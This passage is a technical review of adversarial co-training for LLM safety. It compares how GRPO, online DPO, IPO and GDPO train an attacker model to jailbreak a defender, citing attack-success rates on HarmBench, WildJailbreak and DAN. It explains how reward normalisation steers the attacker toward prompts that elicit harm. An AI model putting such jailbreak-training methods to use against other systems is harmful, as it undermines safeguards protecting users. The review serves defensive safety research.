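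When both methods sampled from the current model, GRPO did better than online DPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though online DPO had the advantage of a pairwise judge. AdvGame's case for online DPO therefore depends heavily on the slow average. Each row reports a single result with no spread over repeated runs, but the gaps are large.

### Why a lag can help one method and hurt the other

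GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group. If an older model wrote the group, that average is out of date. In the invented example below, the slow copy earns an average reward of 0.25 on a prompt, while the current model would earn 0.65. The last two columns show how far an update moves each answer's score inside the model, calculated as the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average.

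| Answer | Reward | Probability, slow copy | Probability, current model | Push when the slow copy writes | Push when the current model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.150 | −0.130 |
| Flat refusal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.075 | +0.175 |

A flat refusal is better than the slow copy's usual answer but worse than the current model's usual answer. Learning from the slow copy's answers therefore makes refusals more likely when they should become less likely.

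GRPO's probability ratio, $w_i$, is meant to correct for answers that come from older weights. In this example, the ratios are 1/3 for the harmful answer, 1 for the refusal and 5 for the helpful answer. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping removes the gradient from the harmful and helpful answers. Only the refusal still affects the update, and it moves in the wrong direction. A real model would change less than this in 19 steps, but small changes in each word's probability add up over a long answer.

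Online DPO trains on pairs of responses and doesn't use an average. If the slow copy writes a refusal and a helpful answer, the judge ranks the helpful one higher, and that ranking is equally useful for training the current model. The copy's lag affects only which pairs it generates.

This explains why online DPO can tolerate a lag, but not why it did so much worse without one. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model learning from its own latest output may overfit to recent changes, and that averaging smooths the updates. The lag itself seems unlikely to help. Suppose each player in the $xy$ game responds to a slow average of the other's position, which moves 5 percent of the way toward the current position at every step. The distance from the equilibrium then grows about 20-fold in 100 steps, compared with 1.64-fold when each player responds to the other's current position.

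Another possible reason is that AdvGame returns the averaged models, not the last trained weights, as its final attacker and defender. The run without averaging presumably returned the last trained weights. If so, the ablation changed both the source of the training text and the weights that were tested. Testing the averaged and last trained weights from the same run would show how much of the benefit comes from using averaged weights for the final model.

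Paulus and colleagues also tried several values of $\gamma$ in a small initial sweep and saw no large differences, so they conclude that using an average matters more than the choice of $\gamma$. That can't hold for every value, because the averaged copy becomes the current model as its lag approaches zero.

### The disagreement over GRPO

Paulus and colleagues report that GRPO was unstable in their training. Rewards fluctuated strongly and stayed lower than in the other two versions, especially for the defender, whose reward on validation prompts was erratic and declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, conclude that GRPO co-training "can be both stable and effective". MAGIC and DACE also train with GRPO.

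Part of the disagreement is about what counts as stable. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly cite the defender's helpfulness on held-out benign prompts, which stayed high in every ablation run. This rules out a collapse into refusal or gibberish, but safety could still vary a lot, as it did in the runs without attacker warm-up. The AdvGame complaint is about swings in reward, which can also happen when the attacker and defender are both improving. The same run could have both high helpfulness and swings in reward.

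AdvGame's GRPO run also partly succeeded. PAIR's success rate against the Qwen defender fell from 45.0 to 15.0 percent and TAP's from 48.8 to 18.1 percent, although online DPO reduced both further. But the rate of harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests rose from 3.9 to 5.8 percent on WildGuardTest and from 1.0 to 4.0 percent on XSTest, while online DPO lowered both. The XSTest increase is only about six prompts.

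Several other choices differ between the four GRPO systems.

| | AdvGame's GRPO version | AdvGRPO | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | One score per answer from a language model | Several GPT-4.1 scores, normalised separately | Qwen3Guard labels | Qwen3Guard labels and a diversity bonus for the attacker |
| Order of updates | Both models in every step | Turns of 10 steps | Turns of 15 steps | Turns of 15 steps |
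| Attacker's preparation | None | 200 steps against GPT-4.1 | Supervised examples | Supervised examples |

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the separate normalisation, the ten-step turns and the attacker's preparation one at a time, and the defender stayed helpful each time, so none of the three is necessary by itself to prevent a collapse in helpfulness. The reward is a likelier explanation for the difference, because AdvGRPO used GPT-4.1 to score answers on several criteria, while AdvGame's GRPO version relied on one score from a 32-billion-parameter model. Paulus and colleagues accept that a better reward or a wider search over settings might have improved their GRPO results. Running AdvGame's GRPO version with AdvGRPO's reward would test this explanation directly.

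The stopping point also matters. Wen and colleagues planned 300 steps for MAGIC but stopped at step 200. The much weaker MAGIC attacker that Yu and colleagues tested came from step 300, so some of its decline may have happened after step 200. DACE provides the best evidence that GRPO co-training can give repeatable results, since its attack success on WildJailbreak varied by only 0.7 points across three full runs.

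AdvGame's third version, which uses IPO, helps to show what a preference-based method needs. Let $h$ be the difference $m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}$ inside the DPO loss, which measures how much more the trained model favours the winner over the loser than the reference model does. If the judge always prefers the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so there is no point at which the update would stop. The standard IPO loss is

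$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest at $h=5$, where $h$ is the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. If $h$ rises above 5, the update pushes it back down. DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. On Qwen, the IPO and online DPO versions nevertheless had similarly steady training curves. Attacks succeeded against the IPO defender 4.7 percent of the time on HarmBench, 7.8 percent on WildJailbreak and 13.0 percent on DAN, close to online DPO's results. In runs this short, DPO's lack of a stopping point doesn't seem to have caused instability.

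### Normalising each reward separately

AdvGRPO's method of normalising each reward channel before adding them up is called GDPO (group reward-decoupled policy optimization):

$$z_{c,i}=\frac{r_{c,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{c,1},\dots,r_{c,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{c,1},\dots,r_{c,G})},\qquad A_i=\operatorname{normalise}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,z_{c,i}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is a reward channel, $w_c$ is its weight, and the final normalisation covers the whole batch. Bullwinkel and colleagues weight the attacker's reward for eliciting harm at 1 and its reward for prompt quality at 0.5.

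In the invented example below, the batch consists of the attacker's four rewrites of one seed. The defender resists well, so harm scores differ by at most 0.1, while quality scores differ by 0.4.

| Rewrite | Harm | Quality | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, elicits nothing | 0 | 0.8 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Clumsy, elicits nothing | 0 | 0.4 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
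| Clumsy, elicits a little | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Polished, elicits a little | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

When the rewards are added first, the attacker learns to write polished prompts that elicit no harm. With GDPO, it learns to favour clumsy prompts that elicit some harm, which makes it a more useful opponent for the defender.

GDPO also magnifies noise. If the harm scores differed by only 0.01, because GPT-4.1 had scored two equivalent answers slightly differently, the advantages in the last column would be the same. A developer could limit this by setting a channel's advantages to zero whenever its scores vary by less than the judge's usual error.

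GDPO changes much less for the defender. Each group of answers responds to either a harmful or a benign request, and only one of the defender's two rewards applies to that group. With only one reward to normalise, GDPO gives the same result as ordinary GRPO before the final batch step. If GDPO makes the defender safer, it probably does so mainly by improving the attacker.

The table adds two versions to the earlier comparison of attacker warm-up. Each version again had three runs of 300 steps, and the figures are means and standard deviations in percent. The version without GDPO added the weighted rewards first. The last version switched between the two models after every step.

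| Test | Full system | Without GDPO | One-step turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 6.0 ± 1.8 |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 22.9 ± 6.6 |
| DAN attack success | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| WildGuardTest attack success | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| XSTest benign compliance | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 96.8 ± 2.1 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |

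Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that GDPO appears especially important for safety, because attack success on WildJailbreak and DAN rises sharply without it. The averages do rise, but none of the differences in this table exceeds the noise. The gap on WildJailbreak is 8.6 points with a standard error of 9.2, and the gap on DAN is 4.4 points, about equal to its standard error. With three runs per version, a gap would need to be nearly three standard errors to be convincing. If the true gap on WildJailbreak were 8.6 points with these spreads, a developer would need about 27 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting it.

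The difference in spread is more suggestive. The standard deviation on HarmBench is four times as large without GDPO, which fits the idea that GDPO makes results more consistent. But with only three runs each, two equally consistent systems would differ this much in spread about one time in nine.

### Turns and joint updates

The fourth column of that table shows the effect of changing how long each model trains before the other takes over. Shortening the turns from ten steps to one made no clear difference. The largest gap, 5.3 points on DAN, is about 1.1 standard errors. Bullwinkel and colleagues label the one-step version as having no alternation, but the models still took turns, so the comparison doesn't test joint updates.

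Paulus and colleagues justify AdvGame's joint updates partly by arguing that alternating optimisation is inefficient and potentially unstable, but they don't compare the two schedules. In the $xy$ game, short alternating turns are more stable than joint updates. AdvGame trains the attacker against the better of the defender's two answers as a substitute for looking ahead. When they removed this substitute, the defender became slightly worse.

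Much longer rounds leave the attacker training against an outdated defender, but the evidence doesn't establish a maximum length. LifelongSA's two long rounds ended in widespread refusal, but its update rule also differs, so the refusal can't be attributed to round length alone.

The order of turns is another untested choice. MAGIC trains the defender first, so the defender learns from the attacker's supervised examples before the attacker adapts to it. DACE trains the attacker first, which also fills the archive with successful attacks before the defender's first turn. These differences probably matter less over more rounds.

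Convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing a turn length between one and 15 steps, though longer turns make the defender's own improvement easier to see in the training curve.

### KL penalties and learning rates

The published settings vary widely. Paulus et al. say they tuned AdvGame's settings extensively, but none of Paulus et al., Bullwinkel et al. or Wen et al. reports an ablation of the KL penalty or the learning rate in co-training.

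| System | KL strength, attacker | KL strength, defender | Learning rate, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| AdvGRPO | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.000002 |
| MAGIC | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |

MAGIC trained a useful defender in 200 steps without a KL penalty. Its Qwen defender still answered nearly all of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so the penalty isn't always necessary to prevent blanket refusal. (Yu and colleagues list a penalty strength of 0.001 for MAGIC, which is still close to none.) These results don't show that MAGIC would do worse with a penalty, or that AdvGame would do better without one.

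The same KL strength can also have different effects in different systems. If a judge's scores became ten times larger, GRPO's advantages would stay the same because GRPO divides by their spread, so the penalty would keep its relative strength. In an objective that uses the raw scores, the penalty would become ten times weaker relative to the reward. Online DPO has no numerical reward to compare the penalty with, and its $\beta$ sets how far each preference can move the model before the update fades.

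The choice of reference model also matters. AdvGRPO trains low-rank adapters and gets its reference model by switching them off. If the attacker's warm-up and co-training use the same adapter, this reference is the base model with no attack training. The penalty would then pull the attacker away from some of what it learned in the warm-up, so a stronger penalty could make the attacker weaker as well as steadier.

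Learning rates are also hard to compare, because AdvGRPO's rate is twice that of the other two systems but applies only to the adapters. Each system's listed rate is the same for attacker and defender during co-training, although the theory of two learning rates favours an attacker that learns faster.

AdvGRPO's learning rate also changes during training, rising over the first 10 percent of the run and then falling along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero over 500 steps, it is at 12 percent of its peak by step 400 and 3 percent by step 450. This could also explain why AdvGRPO's rewards plateau near step 500, since rewards will level off once the two models have almost stopped changing, whether or not they have reached an equilibrium. Continuing the run for another 100 steps at a constant rate would show whether the plateau lasts.

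A useful experiment would vary the penalty and the attacker's learning rate separately, with at least three runs per setting. It should measure both attack success and benign compliance, because a stronger penalty on the defender could lower its safety while making it look more stable.

### Comparing results from different papers

Comparing systems that use different settings is a risky substitute for the missing ablations, because the papers report different safety levels even for the original model. All the figures below are HarmBench attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any co-training.

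| Source | Prompts | Judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Wording not specified | HarmBench's recommended classifier | 18.8 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Plain | GPT-4o | 11.9 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Adversarial | GPT-4o | 31.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | Plain | Qwen3Guard | 25.0 |
| Wen and colleagues | Adversarial | Qwen3Guard | 36.3 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the original model and their own defenders but copied the results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues. In the combined table, Self-RedTeam seems to barely improve on the original model, with 16.8 percent on HarmBench compared with 18.8 percent. In the AdvGame paper, where the 16.8 percent figure first appeared, the original model's figure was 31.6 percent, nearly twice as high.

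Benign compliance scores are also hard to compare across the two papers, because the original model complied with 95.6 percent of XSTest's harmless requests in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests and only 82.4 percent in AdvGame's. Bullwinkel and colleagues report 93.6 and 95.6 percent for their defenders, versus 81.2 percent for AdvGame's. By its own paper's measurements, AdvGame lowered compliance by about one point, rather than the 14 points suggested by comparing its score with the other paper's baseline.

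The cut-off for counting an answer as harmful can explain some of these differences. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the original model's answers to HarmBench's plain requests from 0 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack, which gave a success rate of 25.6 percent. The average score was 2.44, so the remaining answers must have averaged about 1.6. A lower cut-off could have raised the success rate for the same answers.

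Yu and colleagues also copied their baseline results, but they followed MAGIC's evaluation protocol, which makes the comparison more reliable. It would still be worth rerunning the original model to check that the two test set-ups match, since this takes little compute.

Comparing each defender with the original model from the same paper removes some of the mismatch. The table gives the percentage reduction in attack success for Qwen defenders. AdvGame's attacker has 7 billion parameters.

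| Test | AdvGame, online DPO | AdvGame, GRPO | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 85 | 53 | 57 | 75 |
| WildJailbreak | 88 | 68 | 63 | 75 |
| DAN | 72 | 13 | 35 | 39 |
| WildGuardTest | 97 | 79 | 92 | 93 |

These percentages are still rough, because two judges can agree about the original model and disagree about the trained one, as DACE's results showed. With attackers of the same size, AdvGame's supposedly unstable GRPO run and AdvGRPO achieved similar reductions on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, while AdvGRPO did better on DAN and WildGuardTest. AdvGame with online DPO has the largest reduction on every test, but measuring its lead would require a rerun with the same prompts and judge.
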